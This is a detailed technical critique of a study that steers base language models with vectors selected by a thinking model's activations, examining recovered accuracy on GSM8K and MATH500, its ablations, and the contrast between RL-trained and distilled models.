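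According to the abstract, the hybrid steers only 12% of tokens. That figure is for QwQ-32B on MATH500, and the others range from 6.5% to 21.5%. Many tokens in a solution follow almost automatically from the ones before, such as the end of a word or the second half of an equation, and steering at the start of a sentence can determine the rest of it. The share of steered tokens is therefore a poor measure of how much the thinking model contributed, and that model has to process every token anyway.

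### Results on GSM8K and MATH500

Venhoff and colleagues tested five pairs of models on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH500). The base model and the hybrid received the same chain-of-thought prompt, so a difference in prompting can't explain the gains. (The abstract counts three base and four thinking models, but the tables contain four and five.) On GSM8K, the results were:

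| Base model | Thinking model | Base | Hybrid | Thinking | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | distilled Qwen-1.5B | 83.8% | 80.8% | 80.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | distilled Llama-8B | 37.8% | 63.4% | 83.4% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | distilled Qwen-14B | 90.8% | 93.0% | 94.2% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | distilled Qwen-32B | 92.6% | 94.4% | 94.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 92.6% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 57.9% |

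The best figure here, 81.8%, comes from a gain of 1.8 points out of a possible 2.2. All of the scores are consistent with a 500-question test, on which that gain would be nine questions out of a possible 11. One more or one fewer correct answer from the hybrid would move the figure by 9 percentage points. The standard error of a single score in this range is about 1.1 points, half of the 2.2-point gap. QwQ-32B's hybrid gained more over the same base model, 2.2 points, but its figure is only 57.9% because QwQ itself scored higher.

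The ratio doesn't work for the first row, where the thinking model scored lower than the base model and the hybrid fell to the same score. The formula gives −3.0 / −3.0, or 100%, even though steering made the base model worse. The table lists 0.0%, which is more sensible but doesn't follow from the formula. Nasvytis (2025), in *Reproducibility Report for ‘Base Models Know How to Reason’*, set out to repeat the experiment on this smallest pair as a student project, but published only a ten-question pilot.

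Only the Llama pair had much room to improve on GSM8K, and its hybrid gained 25.6 points. Some of that gain may come from stating final answers in a form that a grader accepts, as with the vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained.

MATH500 is the more informative test, because every pair has a gap of at least 12 points:

| Base model | Thinking model | Base | Hybrid | Thinking | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
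| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | distilled Qwen-1.5B | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 17.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | distilled Llama-8B | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | distilled Qwen-14B | 59.1% | 74.6% | 85.7% | 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | distilled Qwen-32B | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |

The headline result is the last row:

(84.4 − 63.4) / (86.4 − 63.4) = 21.0 / 23.0 = 91.3%

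That is a net gain of 105 questions out of a possible 115, which is far too large to be due to chance. If we treat the hybrid's and QwQ's scores as independent, sampling error alone could move the 91% by about 10 percentage points either way, so the hybrid may have matched QwQ or recovered closer to 80%.

The Llama pair, at the other extreme, had the largest gap, 52 points, and the hybrid gained 1.8, which is less than one standard error. The researchers steered this pair the most, at 15.8% of tokens. They suggest that smaller models may have less clean steering directions. That could be right, but we would also see this result if base Llama could not carry out the steps that competition problems need, however well those steps were timed. Ward and colleagues had already found, in the same pair, that base Llama did not respond to a backtracking vector. The results for this pair fit poorly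 with the paper's general claim that base models can perform each reasoning behavior when steered.

### Uneven baselines

Qwen2.5-32B appears twice in the MATH500 table, with a base score of 59.4% in one row and 63.4% in the other. The model, test and prompt should be the same, yet the scores differ by 20 questions. The choice of baseline matters little for QwQ, whose recovery would be 92.6% with the lower one. For the distilled model, the higher baseline would lower the recovery from 57.1% to 49.6%. Two scores for the 14B pair, 59.1% and 85.7%, are also impossible on a single run of exactly 500 questions, so either some answers went unscored or the scores are averages.

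The thinking models' scores matter too, because a low one shrinks the gap. The survey mentioned in the first section lists the distilled Qwen-32B at 94.3% on MATH500, but it scored 86.0% here. A limit on the length of answers could explain this, as could different grading. Measured against 94.3%, the hybrid's 74.6% would be a recovery of 44%. (The comparison is rough, because a longer limit might have helped the hybrid as well.)

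The last two rows of the table share a base model, and their thinking models score almost the same, at 86.0% and 86.4%. Yet the hybrid reached 84.4% with QwQ and only 74.6% with the distilled model, a difference of 49 questions. If thinking models in general learn mainly when to reason, two equally good ones should guide the same base model about equally well. The difference may come from how the thinking models were trained. It may also come from the steering vectors, because each hybrid had its own set, and Venhoff and colleagues later noted that vector training varies noticeably from run to run.

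In October, they concluded from both rows that RL primarily teaches models when to activate skills they already have, and suggested that distillation may work the same way. The claim about RL depended on QwQ-32B, the only thinking model in the study that wasn't distilled from R1. They described it as RL-trained, but it had supervised training on reasoning traces before its RL, and the 2026 version lists it as mixed. So the October study contained no model trained by RL alone. The 2026 results weakened the claim about distillation, because the same distilled pairs recovered much less.

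### The ablations

An ablation removes or scrambles one part of a system to measure how much that part contributes. Venhoff and colleagues ran three ablations on the pair with the best result, Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B on MATH500. In the first, they used only the bias vector. In the second, they kept the bias vector and replaced the category vectors with random directions. In the third, they kept both kinds of trained vector but picked the category at random for each token.

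| Setup | Accuracy | Gain over base | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4% | – | 0% |
| Bias vector only | 76.8% | 13.4 | 58% |
| Bias vector and random vectors | 77.2% | 13.8 | 60% |
| Bias vector and random categories | 77.8% | 14.4 | 63% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 21.0 | 91% |
| QwQ-32B | 86.4% | 23.0 | 100% |

The October paper concludes that the bias vector helps, but that the category vectors are necessary, the learned directions are specific and proper timing is crucial. The comparisons support part of this. Random directions add almost nothing to the bias vector's effect, and the trained vectors also add almost nothing in a random order. The trained vectors add 7.6 points only when the thinking model's activations select them. That gain is about three standard errors, so it is probably real, and it is the paper's best evidence that a thinking model's choice of step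 matters.

But most of the improvement in the table comes from the bias vector, which stays the same whatever the thinking model's activations indicate about the next step. The gap between the base model and QwQ is 115 questions. The bias vector alone closes 67 of those, which is 58% of the gap and nearly two-thirds of the hybrid's total gain. The category vectors, guided by QwQ's activations, close another 38, and 10 remain.

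As with those reward-trained constants, any timing under the bias vector comes from the base model. The 13.4 points it adds may come from well-timed checks or from something simpler, like reaching a final answer more often, but neither explanation fits the idea that the gap is mainly about when to reason. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to look at which 67 questions changed and why the base model had failed them.

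The table shows that the bias vector alone can produce more than half of the recovery (58%), but it doesn't show how much the category vectors could produce alone. They were trained with the bias vector switched on, and no ablation used them without it. On their own, they might recover much more than 33%, because many of the sentences they learned from also share the general style that the bias vector captures.

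The test of timing is also somewhat indirect. Picking categories at random changes *which* vector the hybrid adds, so it tests the choice of step more than the choice of moment. It also lets the category change from one token to the next, although the categories describe whole sentences. A model pushed toward arithmetic on one word and planning on the next may do badly for that reason alone. A fairer control would keep a random category for a full sentence, or apply the right categories in the right order but a few sentences late.

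None of the three ablations removes the perplexity choice. If the researchers kept it in all of them, the thinking model was still selecting tokens in the run with only the bias vector, so the 58% result partly reflects its help. A further ablation could let QwQ's activations choose the category as before but use the base model's own probabilities to choose the strength and window. Accuracy near 84% would make the case for timing much stronger, while a fall toward 77% would mean that the thinking model had been contributing a good deal more than the choice of reasoning step.

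## 2026: the rebuilt hybrid, which steers only where the two models disagree

The version Venhoff and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in July 2026 drops the constant bias vector and the thinking model's choice among candidate tokens, the two features that had made the October result hard to interpret. The new hybrid steers only at positions where the base and thinking models predict different next tokens, and a small trained network sets the steering strength at each one.

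Venhoff and colleagues call their approach constructive model diffing. Model diffing means working out what changed between two versions of a model, usually by searching their activations for features that only one of them has, as the crosscoder studies did. Venhoff's team suspected that reasoning training mainly adds a rule for coordinating many steps over a long answer, which is hard to break down into single features. So they try to build the difference by adding vectors for the reasoning mechanisms and a classifier for the heuristic to the base model, then measure how much of the accuracy gap closes. If most of it closes, they take the added parts as a good description of what training changed. If little closes, training may have added something that these parts can't represent.

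The first inference holds only if each part contains only what its name suggests. If the "when" signal also carried information about what to write next, that would also raise the recovery.

### Training on the disagreements

Training has four steps:

1. The thinking model answers 9,794 questions in at most 2,048 tokens each. About half are competition problems from MATH, and the rest cover university science, theorems and general reasoning.
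2. The base model reads each answer. At every position, the program compares the base model's most probable next token with the token that the thinking model actually wrote. If they differ, it marks a disagreement.
3. The program passes the thinking model's activation at that position through the sparse autoencoder from the earlier version of the method. The strongest feature gives the category.
4. Training adjusts one vector per category, together with the strength network, so that the steered base model gives the thinking model's token a higher probability.

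The program keeps at most 64 positions per category from any one answer. It adds the vector about 37% of the way through the model's layers, as in October. In a 7B model with 28 layers, that is around layer 10. The category for that pair comes from layer 20 of the thinking model.

The shift depends on the base model's activation h and on the category c:

h' = h + α(h, c) · V_c

V_c is the vector for category c, and α(h, c) is its strength. The strength network computes 512 intermediate values from h in the same way for every category, then combines them into one number using weights specific to c. It then applies softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ) to keep the strength from going negative, which turns −3 into 0.05 and 2 into 2.13. The network can therefore change how strongly V_c is applied, but it can't reverse or otherwise change the vector's direction.

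The loss is the cross-entropy on the thinking model's token, counted only at disagreements and balanced across categories:

loss = average over categories c of [average over positions in c of −log p(thinking model's token)]

Suppose a batch has 90 calculation positions with a mean loss of 1 and 10 planning positions with a mean loss of 3. A plain average would be 1.2, and training on it would mostly improve the calculation vector. The balanced loss is 2.0 because it weights both categories equally.

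In October, each vector was trained to make a whole sentence from the thinking model more probable. Now the target at each position is a single token. This suits the hybrid, which makes a new steering decision at every token, but calling each one "a vector that induces a reasoning behavior" overstates what the vectors do, because they are trained only to get the next token right and the two models determine what follows.

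Training and use also differ slightly, because the thinking model samples its training answers with some randomness and doesn't always write its most probable token. Suppose both models prefer "So", but the thinking model gives "So" a probability of 55% and "Therefore" 45%. At the paper's sampling temperature of 0.6, it will write "Therefore" about 42% of the time, and each time the program will record a disagreement. When the hybrid generates text, it wouldn't steer at this point because the two models would agree. Some of the training therefore goes into positions that the hybrid never steers.

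Because training runs vary, Venhoff and colleagues trained three sets of vectors for each pair of models. They built a hybrid from each set, measured how much of the gap it recovered on 788 held-out questions with known answers, and kept the best. These questions don't appear in the benchmarks, so the selection doesn't leak test answers. But the published figures come from the best of three runs, and a single run would probably do somewhat worse.

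### Following one problem

For each token, the hybrid runs both models on the text so far. If they predict the same next token, it writes that token. If they don't, the SAE picks a category from the thinking model's activation, the strength network reads the base model's activation, and the base model predicts again with the shift applied. The hybrid writes this second prediction, whether or not it matches the thinking model's.

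In the paper's example from MATH500, the task is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c|, given that |ax² + bx + c| ≤ 1 for all x between 0 and 1. The answer is 17. Base Qwen2.5-32B gets it wrong, but its hybrid with Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B gets it right, with steering at about 12% of the tokens.

Partway through, the hybrid's text gives the maximum as 1, then continues "However, this seems to be an underestimation" and tries a = 8, b = −8, c = 1. Here is how the procedure could produce parts of that passage. The text is real, but the predictions and categories are invented:

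| Text so far ends with | Base predicts | Thinking model predicts | Category | Hybrid writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is 1." | Therefore | However | Generating Candidate Answers | However |
| "However" | , | , | none | , |
| "consider a =" | 1 | 8 | Performing Calculations | 8 |

In the first row, steering turns the base model away from a wrong answer, which is the kind of event the "when" account describes. The third row is harder to classify. The calculation vector is the same for every problem, so it can't contain the 8, and the base model must already have had 8 as a likely alternative. But the disagreement also indicates that the thinking model wouldn't write 1, which is information about the content of the answer.

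Venhoff and colleagues present the example as steering that induces metacognitive behavior, in which the model monitors its own work, but the details support this less well than the passage suggests. One of their categories for this thinking model is "Evaluating Options", whose sentences often begin with "However" or "But". That category isn't among the six that steered this solution. So either both models predicted the self-check without steering, or a vector with a different label triggered it.

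They also describe the hybrid as searching over candidate values. It tries exactly one set of values, which happens to be right. It could have derived them, because it had already written down the constraints at x = 0, ½ and 1. With f(x) = ax² + bx + c, these give

a = 2f(0) + 2f(1) − 4f(½)

b = 4f(½) − 3f(0) − f(1)

Each value of f is between −1 and 1, so |a| and |b| are at most 8, |c| is at most 1, and the sum is at most 17. The hybrid's solution has no such argument. It contains only the numbers, a check against the three constraints, and a statement that they seem to give the maximum. The base model may have memorized the problem, or the thinking model's signals may have led it to these numbers.

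In the solution, the earlier value of 1 is presented as the output of Python code, but the method includes no way to run code, so the model presumably made it up. The self-check corrected a mistake that a person working on the problem wouldn't have made.

### The size of the strength network

Venhoff and colleagues argue that the hybrid can't succeed by memorizing outputs because it has only 5 to 15 category vectors. This leaves out most of what they trained. The 1.5B RL-trained pair has 10 categories, and its activations have 1,536 entries:

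vectors: 10 × 1,536 = 15,360 numbers

strength network: 1,536 × 512 + 512 + 10 × (512 + 1) = 792,074 numbers

The network is about 52 times as large as the vectors. Both grow in proportion to the model's width, so for K categories the ratio is close to 512/K. It is about 51 for the 7B pair, which also has 10 categories, and about 34 for the 32B pair, which has 15.

Memorized answers are still unlikely, because the network outputs only one number per position and the test problems are new. It's more plausible that the network has learned part of the heuristic. A strength close to zero leaves the base model's original token in place, so the network can in effect cancel an intervention. Its outputs vary a lot. On MATH500, the mean strength was 1.19 with a standard deviation of 0.96 for the 1.5B pair, and 9.95 with a standard deviation of 7.34 for the 32B pair. (The two means aren't comparable,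 since the size of the push also depends on the length of V_c.)

Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the thinking model influences steering strength through training, but they reply that strength never determines which mechanism the hybrid applies. That is right, but strength can still change which token the hybrid outputs, as in the invented multiplication from the October loop.

Still, the network is a clear improvement on the October method, because the thinking model no longer compares finished candidates.

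### The 2026 ablations

Venhoff and colleagues ran four ablations on the 1.5B and 32B RL-trained pairs and averaged the gap recovered over GSM8K and MATH500:

| Setup | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Full hybrid | about 77% in both pairs |
| Random category at each disagreement | 20% to 28% |
| Random directions of the same length | −28% and −13% |
| Random directions and random categories | −8% and −1% |
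| Random positions | −8% (1.5B) and 28% (32B) |

With random categories, the hybrid loses at least 49 of its 77 percentage points, whereas in October it lost only 28 of its 91. The thinking model's choice of vector therefore matters a great deal, and applying just any trained vector at a disagreement is not enough. Some of the loss, though, could be harm done by badly chosen vectors.

Random directions make the hybrid less accurate than the base model, by very roughly 4 to 6 points. This rules out generic disturbance as the explanation for the hybrid's gains, which was a serious possibility because Ward and colleagues had found that plain noise can make a thinking model backtrack more. But the test puts random directions at a disadvantage, because the strength network learned its strengths for the real vectors and may push far too strongly when random ones replace them.

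The third ablation leaves only the trained strengths intact, and the hybrid does about as well as the base model or slightly worse. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the learned directions, not the network, carry the causal signal. But the result shows only that the network doesn't help without the trained vectors. To test how useful the vectors are without the network, researchers could keep them and replace every strength with a constant, such as the category's average. If accuracy fell sharply, the base model's own activations would have been indicating where steering helps, which would be evidence about how much of the "when" the base model already has.

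Steering at random positions is a coarse test of whether timing matters. The 1.5B hybrid steers about 5% of its tokens on MATH500. If it steers the same share at random, only about one in twenty steered tokens will fall on a disagreement, and steering the other nineteen could spoil tokens that both models had right. The drop to −8% is therefore not surprising. The 32B pair still recovers 28%, so some of its gain doesn't depend on exact positions. A finer test would steer at only a random half of the real disagreements, or a few tokens after each disagreement.

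All these percentages also depend on the prompt. The base model and the hybrid both get only an instruction to answer the question, whereas in October both had a chain-of-thought prompt. Venhoff and colleagues chose the bare prompt so that any reasoning would have to come from the vectors, but it also leaves the vectors more accuracy to recover. Qwen2.5-32B scored 92.6% on GSM8K in October and about 69.5% here. Other changes, such as the grading, may explain some of the difference, but vectors that only got the model to work step by step, as a longer prompt can, would recover part of the gap.

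### What the thinking model contributes

The hybrid still runs the thinking model on every token, and without it there would be no way to determine where to steer or in which category. Strictly speaking, then, the ordinary model is never taught when to use its skills, although Venhoff and colleagues write in their summary for a general audience that they recovered most of the ability "just by teaching the ordinary model when to use skills it already had".

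The thinking model supplies more than timing. It chooses the category, it provided the text used to train the vectors, and it now marks every place where its output would differ from the base model's first choice.

This disagreement signal is easy to overlook. It marks where the two models would choose different next tokens, whereas an instruction to backtrack specifies the kind of step to take. The signal is like a teacher clearing their throat whenever a student is about to write something the teacher wouldn't. A student who then switches to their second idea will often get the answer right without having learned when to check their work.

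As a rough upper bound, in a 500-token solution with 25 steered tokens, choosing among 10 categories each time gives at most 83 bits, and choosing which 25 positions to steer gives up to about 143 bits. Most of that information will be useless for solving the problem, and some disagreements are trivial. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes a decoder with the same kind of gate, and in a sample of 38 responses, about 4% of the tokens it replaced differed only in how the tokenizer had split the same text. But the choice of positions can still carry more information than the choice of category, which the "when" account emphasizes.

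The categories support the same conclusion. For the 32B RL-trained pair on MATH500, 37% of the steered positions fall under "Performing Calculations" and 12% under "Numeric Calculation Steps". Some of these are openers such as "Now, let's substitute these values", where the choice is about what kind of step comes next. But in the middle of a calculation, the base model is already calculating, so the thinking model can only disagree about what to write.

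Venhoff and colleagues have two replies. The first is a version of their October argument that a few vectors can't carry enough information to produce correct answers, especially when the RL-trained hybrids steer only about 5% to 12% of their tokens. But the two models already agree on the unsteered tokens, so the hybrid steers at every point where the thinking model would have written something else. And in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), replacing just 1.0% to 4.1% of a base model's tokens with the RL-trained model's choices was enough to reproduce the RL-trained model's accuracy exactly.

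Their second reply cites the ablations, which show that the trained directions, the chosen categories and the positions all matter. But both explanations predict this result. Scrambling the thinking model's signals lowers accuracy whether those signals provide only timing or also hints about content, because it disrupts both.

### Inserting the thinking model's token

The four ablations don't include the direct control, which would keep the disagreement gate but remove the steering. Wherever the two models disagree, the program would write the thinking model's own token, and the base model would continue from there.

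With greedy decoding, the program writes the thinking model's token wherever the two models disagree, and where they agree, the shared token is also the thinking model's first choice. The hybrid must therefore reproduce the thinking model's greedy answer word for word, even if the base model has no ability to reason. This is why the match in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* is exact.

The same argument applies to steering that works perfectly. The training loss rewards the steered base model for predicting the thinking model's token. If the loss reached zero on the hybrid's own text, steering would be the same as inserting that token, and the hybrid would recover 100% of the gap by construction (apart from the difference between greedy and sampled answers). So a high recovery doesn't by itself show that the base model performed a reasoning step, because the vectors may simply have made it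 write the token the thinking model would have written next.

How to interpret the hybrid's accuracy depends on how often the steered token matches the thinking model's token, which can't be determined from the reported recovery rates. If it matches at 60% of disagreements, for example, the program could insert the thinking model's token at a random 60% of disagreements and keep the base model's token at the rest. If this recovered the same share of the gap as steering, token matching alone would explain the hybrid's accuracy. If steering recovered much more, the base model would have been finding useful continuations of its own, which would be good evidence for the "when" account.

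A simpler control would test the disagreement signal alone. Wherever the two models disagree, the program would write the base model's second most probable token, with no vectors, categories or strength network. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* tried a cruder version, a random token from the base model's top 20, which did no better than the base model. Replacing the base model's first choice therefore isn't enough, but its second choice is a much better guess than a random one of twenty and might recover a good part of the gap.

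Even if the steered tokens nearly always matched the reasoning model's, the result would still be evidence about the base model. The vectors don't contain the answer to a new problem, so steering along one of a few fixed directions can produce the right token only if the base model already ranks it fairly high. The result would support the claim that the base model usually did so, which is weaker than the claim that it has separate mechanisms for planning, checking and backtracking and lacks only the rule for using them.

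One good argument against attributing the whole recovery to the thinking model's help is that hybrids built with distilled thinking models recovered only 11% of the gap on average. These hybrids get the same kinds of signals and steer about as many tokens or more, between 12% and 24%. Access to the signals is therefore not enough, and something about the RL-trained pairs makes their base models much easier to steer.

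## 2026: reinforcement learning and distillation compared on nine model pairs

Venhoff and colleagues built hybrids for nine pairs of base and thinking models. They tested each hybrid on GSM8K, MATH500 and a further set of problems from MATH, the collection by Hendrycks and colleagues that also supplied MATH500. The hybrids recovered most of the accuracy gap when the thinking model was RL-trained and very little when it was distilled:

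| Training | Thinking models | Base models | Average gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 32B | Qwen2.5 in the same sizes | about 76% |
| SFT distillation | distilled Qwen-1.5B, Llama-8B, Qwen-14B, Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B | about 8.5% |
| SFT, then RL | QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | about 21% |

The abstract gives 11% for SFT, not 8.5%. The twelve results from purely distilled models (four pairs on three tests) average about 8.5%, and the figure reaches 11% only when QwQ's three results are included. That also gives a rough value for QwQ itself:

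(15 × 11 − 12 × 8.5) / 3 = 21

Rounding could move this figure by two or three percentage points, but QwQ would still be much closer to the distilled models than to the RL-trained ones.

These are averages of ratios, so a result with a small gap counts as much as one with a large gap. This matters little for the RL pairs, whose average would still be about 73% without the smallest Open-Reasoner-Zero model's 107.4%, which looks like a high outlier.

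The small number of independent cases is a bigger concern. One team trained all four RL models with one recipe, and all four distilled models learned from the same teacher, DeepSeek-R1. The twelve results on each side show that the pattern holds across model sizes and several sets of mathematics problems, but not whether it comes from RL and distillation in general or from this recipe and this teacher.

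### One base model, two thinking models

Qwen2.5-32B is the base for a thinking model of each type, which allows a comparison with the base model held fixed. On MATH500, the results were:

| Thinking model | Base | Hybrid | Points gained | Published thinking score | Gap recovered, using the published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 20.7 | 92.2% | 67% |
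| distilled Qwen-32B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 5.4 | 94.3% | 16% |

The published scores are those listed in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*. Venhoff and colleagues made their own measurements of the thinking models and got 14.8% for the distilled pair.

This is the strongest result in the 2026 study. The two hybrids differ by 15.4 points, more than five standard errors on a 500-question test. The choice of denominator can't explain the result, because a gain of 5.4 points would be 76% of the gap only if the distilled model scored 68% on MATH500, and nobody has measured a score that low for it.

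The comparison also rules out differences in base model as a simple explanation of the averages, because both of its hybrids use the same Qwen model. All four RL-trained models started from Qwen2.5, while one of the distilled models started from Llama, which had responded poorly to steering before. The study has no RL-trained Llama, so it does not show whether the 76% would hold outside the Qwen2.5 family.

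### Disagreements and training loss

The RL hybrids steered about 5% to 12% of their tokens, and the distilled hybrids about 12% to 24%. Because a hybrid steers only at disagreements, these figures mean that a distilled model disagrees with its base roughly twice as often as an RL-trained one.

The second measurement is the training loss, which reflects how improbable the thinking model's tokens remain after steering. It ended far lower for the purely RL-trained pairs. Venhoff and colleagues describe this result and the difference in recovery as independent and consistent findings.

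The loss and the recovery are not fully independent, because the same vectors produce both, and a hybrid that reliably writes the thinking model's tokens must also score about as well as that model. The loss helps explain the recovery, but it adds little separate support for a theory about what the model learned in training.

A low final loss can also come from an easy start. Suppose an RL-trained model's token already has a probability of 30% in the base model, and a distilled model's token has a probability of 0.1%. A vector then raises the score of each by 2:

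| | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-trained model's token | 30% | 1.20 | 76% | 0.27 |
| distilled model's token | 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.7% | 4.91 |

The vector is equally strong in both cases and lowers the loss more in the second, but the hybrid writes the thinking model's token only in the first. We would need the loss before steering as well as after to compare the vectors fairly.

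### The same pairs in October and July

Five of the nine pairs had already appeared in October 2025. For the two with 32 billion parameters, the MATH500 results changed drastically:

| Thinking model | Gap recovered, October 2025 | Gap recovered, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 14.3% |
| distilled Qwen-32B | 57.1% | 14.8% |

The first row is the old headline result. The 91% comes from QwQ in October, and the 76% from the Open-Reasoner-Zero family in 2026. Neither the final abstract nor the general-audience summary mentions the 91%, so a reader who knows only that figure could easily mistake the 76% for a slightly lower version of the same result.

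Part of the fall comes from the denominator. In October, the distilled model scored 86.0%. Working backwards from the 14.8%, it must have scored about 97.5% in 2026:

61.0 + (66.4 − 61.0) / 0.148 ≈ 97.5

With that thinking score, October's accuracy gain of 15.2 points would have been a recovery of 40% instead of 57.1%. The rest of the fall, from 40% to 14.8%, happened because the new hybrid added only 5.4 points.

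Several parts of the method changed at once: the prompt, the bias vector, the choice among candidate tokens, the training target for the vectors and the judge that grades the answers. No experiment reverses these changes one at a time, but the October results give some idea of which ones mattered.

The prompt probably mattered little on this test, because Qwen2.5-32B scored between 59% and 64% on MATH500 with either one.

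Losing the bias vector must have hurt performance a lot, since on its own it had added 13.4 of the 21 points that QwQ's hybrid gained in October. Venhoff and colleagues had also used a language model to compare 500 answers written with only the bias vector against the base model's answers. The base model tended to write a bare numbered list of steps. With the vector, it restated the problem, explained why each step made sense, recalled relevant theorems and checked intermediate results. They called this a change of style, although checking intermediate results seems more like reasoning.

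Without the bias vector's contribution, QwQ's October gain is 7.6 points, which is already close to the new result. If the base model again scored about 61% and QwQ scored between 90% and 98%, a recovery of 14.3% would be a gain of 4 to 5 points.

Choosing among candidates also helped in October. For the three smaller pairs, the thinking model could choose from 50 versions of each steered token, one for each combination of ten strengths and five window lengths. In an appendix, these pairs were tested with only the six candidates used for the 32B pairs, and the hybrids scored 3.4 to 8.8 points lower in all six comparisons. On MATH500, the Llama hybrid fell to 22.4%, below its base model's 27.8%.

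The larger set helped both by offering more candidates and by including weaker steering strengths. In the Llama hybrid, the program used the weakest strength, 0.1, at about 70% of the steered tokens. That is nearly the same as not steering, so much of the thinking model's help consisted of keeping the steering weak. The 2026 strength network has to determine when to steer weakly from the base model's activations alone.

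The 91% depended heavily on parts that Venhoff and colleagues later removed, so it should no longer be cited as a measure of how much ability base models already have.

### QwQ changes groups

An earlier abstract on the conference website lists five RL-trained models and four distilled ones. The final abstract lists four of each and one mixed model. Venhoff and colleagues reclassified QwQ-32B from RL-trained to mixed.

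The new label is more accurate, given QwQ's SFT before RL, but it also makes the contrast look cleaner. With the final results, counting QwQ among the RL-trained models would lower their average from 76% to about 65%:

(12 × 76 + 3 × 21) / 15 = 65

The contrast between reinforcement learning and distillation would still hold, but QwQ would count differently as evidence. If SFT teaches a model steps that its base can't perform, and later RL doesn't remove them, then steering the base should have difficulty reproducing a model trained with both. QwQ fits this prediction, but it would be stronger evidence if the researchers had classified it as mixed before they had its results, and the two abstracts suggest that they didn't.

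The claim about distillation changed more than the claim about RL. In October, Venhoff and colleagues suggested that distillation, like RL, might mainly teach timing, but by July they had concluded that it installs new mechanisms. They kept the title *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, though by their account it now describes only RL-trained thinking models.

### New skills, or skills that steering didn't reach

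Venhoff and colleagues interpret the 2026 results to mean that RL mostly teaches heuristics for using mechanisms the base model already has, while distillation adds mechanisms. In their summary for a general audience, they write that the failure with distilled models "means that training had taught them genuinely new skills".

That doesn't follow. A failure to steer the base model may mean that it lacks the skill, but it may also mean that these vectors couldn't bring the skill out. The matched pair gives a good reason to suspect the second explanation for at least part of the gap. Guided by Open-Reasoner-Zero, the same Qwen2.5-32B reached 81.8% on the same test. Measured against the distilled model's implied score of about 97.5%, that would be a recovery of

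(81.8 − 61.0) / (97.5 − 61.0) = 57%

So more than half of the distilled model's advantage on MATH500 can be had by steering the base model, with its weights unchanged. The hybrid guided by the distilled model reached only 15%. New skills might account for the 43% that neither hybrid recovered, but they can't be needed for the part that one of them did. (Open-Reasoner-Zero also contributed hints about which tokens to write, so the 57% isn't a pure measure of what the base model can do.)

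The October hybrid's result suggests the same conclusion. That hybrid used the same base and distilled models as the 2026 hybrid and reached 74.6%, which is 8 points higher.

The distilled models may have learned a different way to solve the same problems. The October categories for the distilled Llama model include "Expressing Uncertainty" and "Verifying Intermediate Steps", with the example "Wait, but hold on, is that correct?" Those for the distilled Qwen-1.5B include "Self-correction cues". The three smaller Open-Reasoner-Zero models have no such categories.

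This gives some support to a narrower form of Venhoff and colleagues' account. Base models may be unable to self-correct in R1's style on command, which would fit Ward and colleagues' failure to make base Llama backtrack. It also limits what can be concluded from the RL result. If the vectors for RL-trained models mainly produce calculations, plans and restatements, the 76% recovery is mostly evidence about those steps, with little bearing on backtracking.

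The RL models do reflect to some extent. Hu and colleagues counted answers from Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B that contained "wait", "recheck", "retry", "alternatively" or "however". Correct answers with these words were longer than the average answer throughout training, and around step 680 their length began to rise faster, together with the reward. But "however" is common in ordinary explanations. An SAE with ten categories may also lack one for a behavior that occurs in a small share of sentences.

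### Distance from the base model

A simpler explanation for the contrast is that RL changed these models less. RL reinforces only the model's own attempts, so its outputs tend to stay close to what the base model would write, whereas distillation trains the model to imitate another model's text.

Developers often add a penalty to RL that keeps the new model's predictions close to the starting model's. Hu and colleagues trained the Open-Reasoner-Zero models without one, so if those models stayed close to their starting models, learning from their own attempts would have to be enough to keep them there. At each training step, the 7B and 32B models generated 64 answers to each of 128 questions, but each answer received only one reward, whereas distillation gives a target at every token.

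The share of steered tokens fits this explanation, and a small difference in distance can have a large effect on accuracy. Suppose each disagreement has a 2% chance of ruining a solution because the steered token is a bad one. Then 45% of solutions would survive 40 disagreements, but only 16% would survive 90. The recovery would be very different even though the vectors are equally good per token.

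Closeness to the base model is compatible with the "when" account. A model that had learned only better timing would stay close to its base, since it would write the same kinds of steps and differ only in where a new one begins. But many other changes would also keep it close, such as slightly better arithmetic or a stronger preference for methods that usually work. A low disagreement rate is therefore not good evidence for the "when" account, even though the account predicts it.

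One experiment could separate the effect of the training method from the effect of distance from the base model. Researchers would fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B with ordinary SFT on answers written by Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, so the student would learn by imitation, but from text close to what its base model already writes. If its hybrid recovered about 15% of the gap, imitation itself would seem to make a model hard to rebuild. If it recovered about 70%, the difference would come from the text rather than the training method, and it would be wrong to conclude that "RL teaches when, distillation teaches how".

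A second version would distill R1's answers into the base model only briefly, stopping when the disagreement rate matched that of the RL-trained model. This would take less compute, but the thinking model might be too weak to leave a useful gap.

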